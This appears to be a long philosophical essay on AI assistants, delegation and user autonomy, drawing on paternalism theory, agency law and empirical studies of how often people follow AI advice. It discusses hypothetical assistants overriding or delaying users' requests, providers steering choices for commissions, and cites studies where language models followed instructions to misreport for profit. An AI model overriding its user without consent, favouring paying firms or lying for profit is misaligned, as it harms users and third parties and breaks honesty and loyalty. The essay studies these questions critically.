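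Mill also argues that choosing for oneself has value even when one chooses worse. He thinks that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. Choosing also develops a person's judgement, which Mill compares to a muscle that grows only with use. C1 doesn't affect this argument, because even a perfect assistant can't exercise a user's judgement for her.

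Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), describes Mill's case against paternalism as partly utilitarian and partly based on the absolute value of free choice. The utilitarian part creates only a presumption against interfering, which a very good assistant might overcome. Arneson, in another article called *Paternalism* (1998), describes the reply that a policy of permitting paternalism may do more harm than good in the long run, which doesn't require treating free choice as absolute. For example, a rule that lets the better decider interfere will also encourage people who wrongly think they decide better to interfere, including the makers of mediocre assistants.

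Mill says that people with better judgement may claim only the "freedom to point out the way", so they may advise others but not overrule them. It is harder to say whether this rules out delegation, because a woman who asks an assistant to decide for her is also living in her own way.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, also by Dworkin, defines a paternalistic act by three conditions:

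1. It interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy.
2. She has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit her.

An assistant meets all three conditions if it refuses to send our user's acceptance because it predicts that she will be unhappy in the new city. It doesn't meet them all if it accepts the job after she has told it to decide, because she consented.

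Mill gave the example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist who couldn't warn him would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knew about the damage, and would let him cross if he did. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. Joel Feinberg defended the soft view, which allows us to inform people and point out flaws in their reasoning when they aren't acting fully voluntarily, but requires us to respect the choice they then make. So if our user wants the job because the office is near a station, and the assistant finds that the station has closed, it may hold her email until it tells her. If she still wants the job, it should send the email.

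Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A weak paternalist would make someone wear a seatbelt if she prefers safety to convenience, while a strong paternalist would do so even if she prefers convenience. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether a person is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self, or by a wholly external one. Appealing to an ideal self is risky here because a company could defend almost any interference as what the user would want if she were wiser.

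Assistants more often influence people through defaults, such as filling in a pension contribution of 8% that the user can change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call such defaults nudges, because they predictably change behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing incentives. A nudge of this kind is usually not paternalism on Dworkin's definition, since the user has lost no liberty. It might still limit her autonomy if she would reject its influence once she learned of it. An assistant can reduce this risk by explaining why it chose the figure, and the explanation may not make the default much less effective. In a study of end-of-life care cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a default worked just as well when researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults are usually effective.

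Defaults that take effect without a reply are more serious. If the assistant writes that it will accept the job at noon unless the user objects, and she is in a meeting until one, it will have accepted without her consent. This is legitimate only if she agreed beforehand that silence would count as a yes.

### Whether a user can validly consent

Raz's account of when to defer may explain why a user would be wise to delegate a decision, but not whether she has delegated it. Her consent is valid only if she knows what she is agreeing to, is capable of understanding it, agrees freely, sets limits on her consent, and can withdraw it.

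If an assistant negotiates a user's salary, she doesn't need to approve every sentence, just as a client doesn't approve everything her lawyer says. But she should know whether the assistant is allowed to accept an offer or tell the employer that she would take $5,000 less. She also needs a rough idea of how often it makes mistakes. Someone who clicks "allow" without knowing these things has not given informed consent.

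A user's capacity to consent can vary from hour to hour. If she orders a $900 sofa while drunk at two in the morning, a shop assistant would probably notice her state, but an AI assistant may see only a correctly spelled request. A spending limit that she sets when sober would protect her without requiring the assistant to judge whether she is drunk.

A user's agreement is less voluntary if her employer accepts travel bookings only through the assistant, or if the software keeps asking for permission until she chooses "always allow" to make it stop.

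Limits on what an assistant may do without asking matter most for messages. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send emails, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. Emailing a professor had the lowest rating for trust (3.10) and the highest for wanting the agent to ask first (4.65). The students didn't react the same way when the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, although that task had higher stakes.

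Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an agent that does something the user would not have authorised, even if the result is good. The students felt it when the agent acted without showing them what it was about to do. The study had 20 students and only one task that involved writing to another person, so it can't show whether they minded more that the email couldn't be unsent or that someone else would see it. Either way, our user should specify permitted actions as well as a goal. She might let the assistant search for flats under $2,000 a month and draft messages to landlords, but require it to ask before sending any.

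Withdrawing permission doesn't undo what the assistant has already done. Buyers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover a hotel room booked for particular dates. The user's prior approval therefore matters more for a hotel booking than for a pair of shoes. Permission that the user could never withdraw would be worse than any single booking. Mill defended freedom of choice but argued that people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up.

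### What a human agent would owe her

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the US rules for people who act for others, such as estate agents and lawyers. An agent must act within the authority the client has given, be loyal to the client's interests, and disclose facts the client would want to know, including conflicts of interest. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them rather than as agents, so these duties don't apply directly to an assistant. They are still a useful standard for the company that provides it.

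Suppose our user asks the assistant to book a removal firm, and two firms are equally good. One charges $1,800, and the other charges $2,000 and pays the assistant's provider $150 for each booking. A loyal agent would choose the cheaper firm. A human agent who chose the more expensive one and secretly kept the $150 would normally have to give that money to the user. The assistant has no use for money, but its provider could train or instruct it to favour firms that pay.

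In September 2025, OpenAI began letting people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged the sellers a fee. The company said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. It also said that ChatGPT ranked sellers of the same product partly by whether they used the new service.

Disclosure helps a user more with advice than with delegation. If the assistant only recommends a firm and mentions the $150 payment, she can look at the cheaper firm herself. If it books the firm for her, she may learn about the payment only from the receipt. A provider that wants to earn from delegated choices should therefore get her consent to the conflict of interest before the assistant starts choosing. Better still, the provider could take no commission on choices she won't review.

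### Refusing a request made in anger

Sometimes a person wants an agent to disobey her. Suppose a user, while calm, tells her assistant never to send a resignation letter when she is angry. Months later, after a row with her manager, she tells it to send one immediately. If the assistant refuses, it follows her earlier instruction but breaks the later one.

The usual comparison is with Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until they had passed the Sirens. One could argue for following the January instruction because she gave it calmly and foresaw exactly this situation. Even a soft paternalist could accept a delay, since her anger may make the new request less than fully voluntary. But her anger may be justified. If her manager has just told her to falsify the accounts, resigning may be the best thing she could do. Letting the assistant decide when she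 is too angry to be obeyed also gives it a great deal of power over her.

Whether the earlier or the later self should prevail depends partly on how long the change lasts. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his future estates to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her. Decades later, he does beg her. His new values may be settled by then, and it is unclear why his younger self should overrule them. Anger is an easier case because it passes. Our user wants to resign tonight, but she will probably endorse her January instruction again the next morning, so her earlier and later judgments both count against resigning.

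If she doesn't endorse the delay the next morning, the assistant should send the letter. A better instruction would therefore be to hold every resignation letter until nine the next day and then ask her again. Because this covers every resignation letter, the assistant doesn't have to judge how angry she is. She can still send the letter from her own account, and the assistant should tell her if waiting would make her miss a deadline.

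### What people hand over and what they keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Between April and July 2026, each person rated nine imagined tasks from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| Area | Average rating | Wanted AI to do the whole task |
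|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10.0% |

Across all nine areas, people wanted AI to do the whole task in 15.0% of ratings and none of it in 16.0%. For mental health, 31.8% chose none. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more, and people who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted it to do less. Privacy concerns made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for other factors.

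Many participants wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say. One wanted it to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The paper emphasises this arrangement, but only 8.8% of the classifiable written answers explicitly reserved approval or control, though others may have taken it for granted. The participants were also unusually favourable to AI, with 62% reporting a positive attitude, and they were imagining the tasks. That may be why communication ranks so high here, whereas the students who had just watched an agent send an email were worried by it.

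People also distinguish an adviser's verdict from the reasons given for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight dilemmas. One was whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Each person saw replies from three AI advisers and chose the one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

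For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party because being there shows care. Another recommended going because it would strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not exhausting oneself. Participants chose the adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite verdict 40% of the time, the one that matched both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their verdict 29% of the time.

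This may mean that people like a challenge that starts from what they care about. But Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred verdict from the questionnaire without asking what they would do, so some participants may have chosen the "opposite" verdict because they agreed with it.

The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. The larger effect was on whether they wanted an adviser at all. They refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who could draft a message, and 38% of choices about who could act for them. The consulting and acting tasks were the same, though the drafting tasks were different, so the rise from 12% to 38% is good evidence that people who accept advice may still not let an adviser act for them.

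### People who never agreed

A user can consent only for herself. If she has a dog and tells the assistant to get a flat as cheaply as it can, it may tell the landlord that she has no dog, and the landlord hasn't agreed to negotiate with a program that lies for her. Delegating may appeal to her partly because she can benefit from the lie without having asked for it.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In one, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

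| How the rolls were reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| The participant chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could ask for profit without saying how to get it. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which made the contrast look sharper than it was, but the main results held when the researchers measured the size of the reported die rolls instead.

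In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models obeyed about 60% in a tax task and 95% in the dice task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message was the most effective remedy. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current assistants may refuse more often. In the dice task, participants didn't request significantly more cheating from machines than from people. In the tax task they requested slightly more, intending machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%.

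Delegation doesn't always make people treat others worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that delegating made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to work together to avoid a shared loss. In a 2025 experiment, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed over about 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other person couldn't tell. Payoffs did not fall, though the people on the other side might still object to not being told.

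Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that outsourcing a high-stakes decision to an AI can wrong the person affected, even if the AI reaches the same conclusion as a human expert. People are owed recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a moral agent. A judge or doctor shows it by endorsing the decision as her own and facing what it will mean for this person's life, which someone who only passes on a system's output does not do. Susienka adds that people who keep outsourcing such decisions weaken their own capacity for responsibility, and concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases.

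A patient might reasonably prefer an accurate system to a doctor who deliberates carefully but gets it wrong. But a doctor can use the system, check its recommendation and take responsibility for it, so patients don't always have to choose between the two. Susienka doubts that human approval is enough, since people tend to accept a system's output. He quotes Karen Yeung's warning that supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they barely control.

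Susienka's cases involve official duties, but something similar applies within families. If the assistant decides that our user should move and emails the news to her sister, who relies on her for lifts to hospital, the sister could feel wronged even if moving is the right decision. Our user can avoid this by taking advice rather than delegating: she considers the recommendation, makes the decision herself and tells her sister in person.

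### Who answers for a mistake

An assistant can't pay compensation or be ashamed, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When his case went to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay.

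The same reasoning could count against a user who has an assistant deal with others for her. Most American states have adopted a law under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If the user tells a landlord that her assistant handles her lease, and it agrees to more rent than she privately allowed, she may have to pay the higher rent. This seems fair to the landlord, who had no way to know her limit.

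Responsibility between her and the provider should depend on the cause. If she gave a reckless instruction, such as getting the flat by any means necessary, the fault is largely hers. If she set a clear limit and the assistant exceeded it, the fault lies mainly with the company that built it, though she may find it hard to hold the company liable. Under new European Union rules that apply from December 2026, software makers can be liable for defects that cause harms such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data, but not for purely financial loss. She would have to use contract or consumer law to recover the extra rent.

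## How often people follow AI advice, and with what results

If an assistant only gives advice, the user still makes the final decision. This protects her from bad advice only if she sometimes rejects it, and the evidence suggests that people reject AI advice less often than they should.

### A British trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the main trial on personal decisions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the AI's advice.

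Of the participants who had discussed a personal problem with the model, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose advice came up in chats about their hobbies. Telling the model to give more practical advice, or to follow safer methods drawn from psychological therapy, made no detectable difference to how often people followed its advice. Giving it the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

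People did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. The researchers used a language model to estimate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was. Participants followed even the most serious recommendations more than 60% of the time. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

The team has since enlarged the trial. A Japanese summary of the paper's fourth version, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), gives a total of 6,474 participants and three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the newer Gemini 3 Pro. In each of the eight groups that discussed a personal problem, 75% to 79% said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the control group. In both versions, people followed health advice most often and career advice least often, a gap of 8 to 10 percentage points.

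The advice did not make people happier for long. In the 2025 version, people who had discussed a personal problem felt worse right afterwards than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. In the larger version, both groups felt better after the conversation but had returned to their starting level two to three weeks later. People who sought personal advice had no lasting advantage over the control group with any of the three models.

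People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not. But in the 2025 version, this was equally true of people who had followed advice about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

### Self-reports and single conversations

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the control group is a fair comparison. But the trial measured what people said they had done, and "following the advice" is vague. If an assistant tells our user to update her CV, ring a recruiter and think about resigning, she may answer yes after only updating her CV. More than half of the control group reported following advice from a chat about hobbies, which also shows how easily people say yes.

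The trial had no group that received no advice, so it can't show how many people would have done the same anyway. Our user may have half decided to ring the recruiter before she asked. But people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which they are unlikely to have been planning to do already. This suggests that the advice changed what some people did. The trial also had no group advised by a human, so a sensible friend might have achieved the same 75%.

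The results on well-being are weak evidence against C1, the claim that the assistant makes better decisions. Three weeks is too short to tell whether someone chose the right job, and a person who was right to leave her partner may feel terrible for months. The trial also compared two kinds of conversation, while a test of C1 would have to compare the assistant's decisions with the participants' own. The results do count against the weaker claim that people usually feel better after talking through a problem with an assistant than after talking to it about gardening.

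Studies of a single conversation also miss effects that build up through regular use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, and were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. They also saw more people and spent more time with them. Some said they had asked people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on treating the assistant as a friend.

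The British trial also doesn't show whether people would have followed bad advice, because an automatic filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. In the larger version of the trial, the filter caught 0.33% of replies, which would otherwise have reached 73 people. Also, nobody knew the right answer to most of the problems people discussed.

### Planted wrong answers

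Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this difficulty by using puzzles and deliberately making the AI give wrong answers. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

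In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory. A third had no AI, and the rest could consult GPT-4o in a window beside the question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. They then adopted its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

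| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People with access to the AI were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for those without it), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while continuing to think about the rest.

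The 79.8% figure overstates how much the AI swayed people. Someone who would have answered 10 cents without help still counts as following the AI if it also says 10 cents, and more than half of the answers people gave without AI were wrong. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. It may understate the effect on those who consulted the AI, because it includes questions on which people never opened the chat.

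People can get better at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, the researchers gave about half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%). The quality of an AI's reasons matters too. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

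Unfortunately, our user won't get this kind of feedback on a career move.

### What a veto is worth

We can use these rates to estimate roughly how much a veto improves decisions. Suppose an assistant gives the right answer 80% of the time, and a user would be right 50% of the time on her own. She sees every answer and can reject it. She accepts right and wrong answers at the rates from the first experiment, so she rejects 20.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that when she rejects a wrong answer, she finds the right one half the time.

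The assistant is right and she accepts: 0.8 × 0.927 = 0.742

The assistant is wrong, and she rejects its answer and finds the right one: 0.2 × 0.202 × 0.5 = 0.020

Total: **76%**

She does much better than she would alone, but worse than the 80% she would get by accepting all of the assistant's answers. Over 100 questions, she corrects about two of the assistant's mistakes by overruling it, but replaces about six of its right answers with wrong ones.

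The result depends on how well she detects mistakes and how well she corrects them:

| Her rates of accepting and rejecting | She corrects half of the mistakes she rejects | She corrects all of them |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first experiment | 76% | 78% |
| As in the group with payment and feedback | 78% | 82% |

Her veto gives better results than accepting everything only in the last case. The veto would also help if the assistant were less accurate. With the rates from the first experiment, and if she corrects half of the mistakes she rejects, the assistant would have to be right less than about 58% of the time.

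But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the two mistakes she corrects are, on average, more than three times as serious as the six she introduces, the veto is worth having. Stopping an assistant from signing a disastrous lease could easily make up for turning down six good restaurants, so she has reason to keep a veto over the lease and let the assistant choose the restaurants.

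The puzzles also had the same right answer for everyone, and participants had no private information to add, whereas our user may reject a recommendation for a good reason that the assistant doesn't know. People with professional experience may also be better at judging when to overrule an AI. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which giving a human banker the final say over an AI's investment advice did not make the advice worse.

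The user's ability to reject advice is not a strong safeguard if she accepts four out of five wrong answers, and on these puzzles she would also feel more confident than if she had worked alone. For many questions, taking an assistant's advice is therefore closer in practice to letting it decide than it seems.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists used to worry that people would ignore good advice from machines. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a formula make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a formula's.

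In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked people to make numerical estimates, showed them advice, and measured how far they moved their estimates towards it. If someone guesses 100, is advised 200 and changes her answer to 140, she has moved 40% of the way. Ordinary people moved further when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than from other people. Professional forecasters gave algorithms' advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

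The two results are compatible because the studies tested different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose who would make the forecasts, often after seeing the formula fail, while Logg and colleagues measured the influence of advice from an algorithm whose mistakes people had not seen. Both studies predate assistants that can explain and defend their advice in conversation.

Later work by Dietvorst and colleagues gives another reason to keep a veto. In 2018, they reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect formula if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. If our user would refuse to use an assistant she could not overrule, she would never get the 80% that comes from delegating fully, so the fair comparison is between the 76% she gets with a veto and the 50% she would get alone.

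### Preferring people and following machines

A recent set of experiments at City St George's, University of London, measured preference and influence separately. Kappes and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,250 people whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or from AI, and most chose a person. According to a Ukrainian news report, Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, participants then made an investment decision with real money at stake. They next received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser and could change their decision. The AI's advice changed their decisions as much as the human's did.

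The researchers compare this to learning styles, where someone may prefer watching a video but learn more from reading. Our user might say she would never let a machine tell her what to do with her savings, but still move them when one gives her a plausible reason.

Studies of imagined choices can give a different result. The Conversation's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* describes a study in which 3,600 Americans imagined receiving advice about the stock market and were generally less likely to follow it if they knew that AI had been involved. Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* reports that people preferred human experts to AI in finance and, more strongly, in medicine. When people only imagine a decision, they may answer according to which adviser they prefer. The City St George's experiments are a better guide to what people do once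 they have read the advice and have money at stake, at least for investments. Dislike of AI could still stop people from asking it for advice at all.

Disliking AI therefore offers little protection against an assistant's bad advice, and knowing that its provider has a financial interest may not offer much more. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better by any reasonable standard. A chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade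 also changed people's choices, but significantly less.

So the user might still book the more expensive removal firm even if her assistant disclosed that its provider earns a commission from that firm. She would be safer if she looked up a few prices before asking the assistant.

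## What autonomy means when advice is usually followed

Even if a user takes nearly all of her assistant's advice, that alone doesn't show that the assistant is making her decisions. Two patients might both take every pill their doctors prescribe. The first chose her doctor carefully, asks what each new drug is for, and would get a second opinion if a dose looked odd. The second would take anything a doctor gave him. Both follow all the advice they get, so the difference would show only if they were given a bad prescription.

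Suppose Nora and Iris each received 100 recommendations from the same assistant last year and followed 95. Nora looked closely at the 20 that were expensive or hard to reverse, and turned down five of them. Iris never checks anything, and the five she didn't follow were in messages she forgot to open. If a faulty update made every tenth recommendation bad, Nora would probably catch some of the most serious mistakes, while Iris would catch none.

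Autonomy means governing one's choices by one's own reasons and values. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, and therefore about what, if anything, Iris lacks.

### Endorsement on reflection

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people, unlike other animals, have desires about which of their desires should move them. One of his examples is an addict who takes a drug because he craves it, but wants not to be moved by the craving. Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) similarly defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them. On this view, a monk who has thought about monastic discipline and wants it can be autonomous while obeying orders all day.

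Nora has thought about how she uses the assistant and approves of it, so she has everything this account requires. Iris may too, if she considered the matter, decided she would rather spend her evenings painting than comparing insurance policies, and is glad of the arrangement. If she would be dismayed to see how little she now thinks for herself, she lacks the endorsement the account requires. If the question has never occurred to her, she may have the capacity Dworkin describes but not have used it.

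But endorsement can come from the wrong source. An assistant that praised Iris for trusting it might make her approve of trusting it. In 1976, Dworkin added the requirement that nobody has manipulated the reflection behind her approval. This helps, but it means we can't tell whether Iris is autonomous just by asking whether she is happy with the arrangement.

### Responsiveness to reasons

Another approach is to consider how a person would act if her reasons were different. In *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) ask whether the process that leads to an action would respond to good reasons for acting otherwise, and whether that process is the person's own. Their theory is about moral responsibility, but the same questions apply to autonomy. Suppose Nora and Iris both have dogs, and the assistant recommends a flat where the lease forbids them. Nora reads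 the lease and refuses, while Iris signs it, so only Nora has responded to the reason against taking the flat.

A defender of Iris can reply that the assistant responds to reasons on her behalf. With information about the dog, it would have recommended a different flat, so her life may fit her reasons better than if she had chosen everything herself. Someone who follows a navigation system also takes the right turns for good reasons, without knowing those reasons.

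The reply works only if the assistant's sensitivity to reasons can count as Iris's own. This is plausible for the driver, because she would notice if the system told her to turn into a lake. Iris would not notice a similar mistake, so her choices respond to her reasons only as long as the assistant does. If it stopped, she would go on following its advice as before.

### Relational accounts

On relational accounts, autonomy also depends on a person's relations with others. Marina Oshana argues in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006) that someone whom others effectively control isn't autonomous, even if she is content and they treat her well. Nora's autonomy could fall short on this account too, if the assistant holds the only organised record of her finances and health and its provider doesn't let her take the record elsewhere. She would then find it very hard to leave if the company doubled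 the price or started favouring firms that pay it, however carefully she checked each recommendation.

Andrea Westlund (2003) discusses a person who defers to someone else in everything and wholeheartedly endorses doing so. Westlund thinks this person's autonomy depends on whether she is ready to answer for her deference when others challenge it. If Iris's sister asks why she is moving away, "the assistant recommended it" is a reasonable start. Iris could then explain why she trusts the assistant about jobs, and why she is willing to trust it about this one. But if she has to ask the assistant what to say next, she isn't answering for herself.

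These accounts disagree most about Iris when she is content. She passes the endorsement test if nobody has manipulated her, but fails the other two if she would follow terrible advice and couldn't explain why she follows any of it. Failing seems like the right result, because her contentment depends partly on her never having noticed a mistake.

### Raz on when to defer

Someone can be autonomous and still defer foolishly, or refuse to defer when she should. Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, which an earlier section drew on to fill in P5, addresses this problem. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and a 2006 article set out three parts of the view that matter here:

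1. **The normal justification thesis.** Someone normally has authority over you if you would comply better with your own reasons by following her directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
2. **Pre-emption.** Her directive replaces the reasons it was meant to reflect. You don't add it to them as one more consideration.
3. **The independence condition.** The matter must be one on which acting correctly is more important than deciding for yourself.

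Pre-emption prevents double counting. Suppose an assistant works out that Nora owes $3,400 in tax after allowing for her pension payments. If she then subtracts something for the pension, she counts it twice and pays too little. Pre-emption can also make a user more accurate. In the earlier veto example, a user who rejected answers as people did in the puzzle experiment got 76% right, but she would have got 80% by accepting them all.

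This is the best argument for deferring to an assistant. Iris doesn't have to admire the assistant or give up her own aims, because its authority comes from helping her achieve them.

The independence condition sets the limit. We can treat it as a comparison, although Raz doesn't put numbers on it. Suppose the better of two options is worth 10 points more to Nora. The assistant would pick it 80% of the time, and she would pick it 70% of the time.

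Average gain from deferring: (0.8 − 0.7) × 10 = **1 point**

If making this choice herself is worth more than one point to her, she should make it. She might feel this way about naming her child or writing to a bereaved friend. If the choice were between two cancer treatments and the difference were 200 points, deferring would gain her 20 points on average, and she would need a much stronger reason to decide alone. Raz's condition identifies what she has to compare, but not how much deciding is worth to her.

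Stephen Darwall (2010) objects, much as Estlund did, that the normal justification thesis doesn't establish a right to be obeyed. Nora doesn't wrong a financial expert by ignoring him, even if she would save more by obeying him. Darwall seems right, so Raz's view can't justify an assistant overriding anyone, though it can still give Nora an excellent reason to let the assistant decide.

Jennifer Lackey raises a different problem. If an expert's word replaces a person's own reasons for belief, that person has nothing left with which to recognise an outrageous claim. Raz allows people to reject directives that are clearly mistaken, and distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If we add up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and get a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong, though the error may be tiny. An answer that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone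 repeats the whole sum. So Nora can defer to the assistant on her budget and still refuse a flat whose rent is more than her salary, without redoing the calculations. She may still follow advice that contains a large mistake if the mistake isn't clear.

The user also needs evidence that she follows her own reasons better by deferring to the assistant than by deciding for herself, and this evidence goes out of date. A doctor who was reliable last year is probably still reliable, but a provider can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and the new model may be better at tax questions and worse at questions about leases.

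### Deferring about right and wrong

Many philosophers think that something is wrong with deferring even to a reliable adviser on moral questions. Alison Hills (2009) gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

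For Hills, moral understanding is a set of abilities. Someone who has it can explain in her own words why an act is wrong and work out what to do in similar cases. It matters because it makes her more reliable when nobody can advise her, lets her justify herself to the people she affects, and lets her do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

Suppose the assistant tells our user that it is acceptable for her to move away as long as she first arranges other transport for her sister's hospital visits. If the user accepts this without understanding why, she may not know what to do when her father later needs help that a taxi can't provide. She would also have little to tell her sister, who is owed a better explanation than that the assistant approved the move.

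The reply is that doing the right thing matters more than understanding why it is right. David Enoch (2014) argues that if deferring to a more reliable adviser lowers the risk of wronging someone, we should defer, because otherwise we make other people bear a risk for the sake of our own moral achievement. If our user would misjudge what she owes her sister and the assistant wouldn't, the sister has good reason to hope the user takes its advice.

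Enoch's argument is strongest when a decision can't wait and someone else would suffer from a mistake. It assumes that we can identify the more reliable adviser, which is harder in ethics than in forecasting because no later event shows who was right. Some models changed their moral ratings when researchers added a phrase about the writer's feelings, which is a reason for caution. Our user usually has time to ask for reasons. Hills accepts that people can use a moral opinion as advice, by thinking about it critically and reaching their own conclusion. If our user learns from the assistant that her sister planned her treatment around the lifts, she may see why this creates an obligation, and then she no longer has to choose between acting rightly and understanding why.

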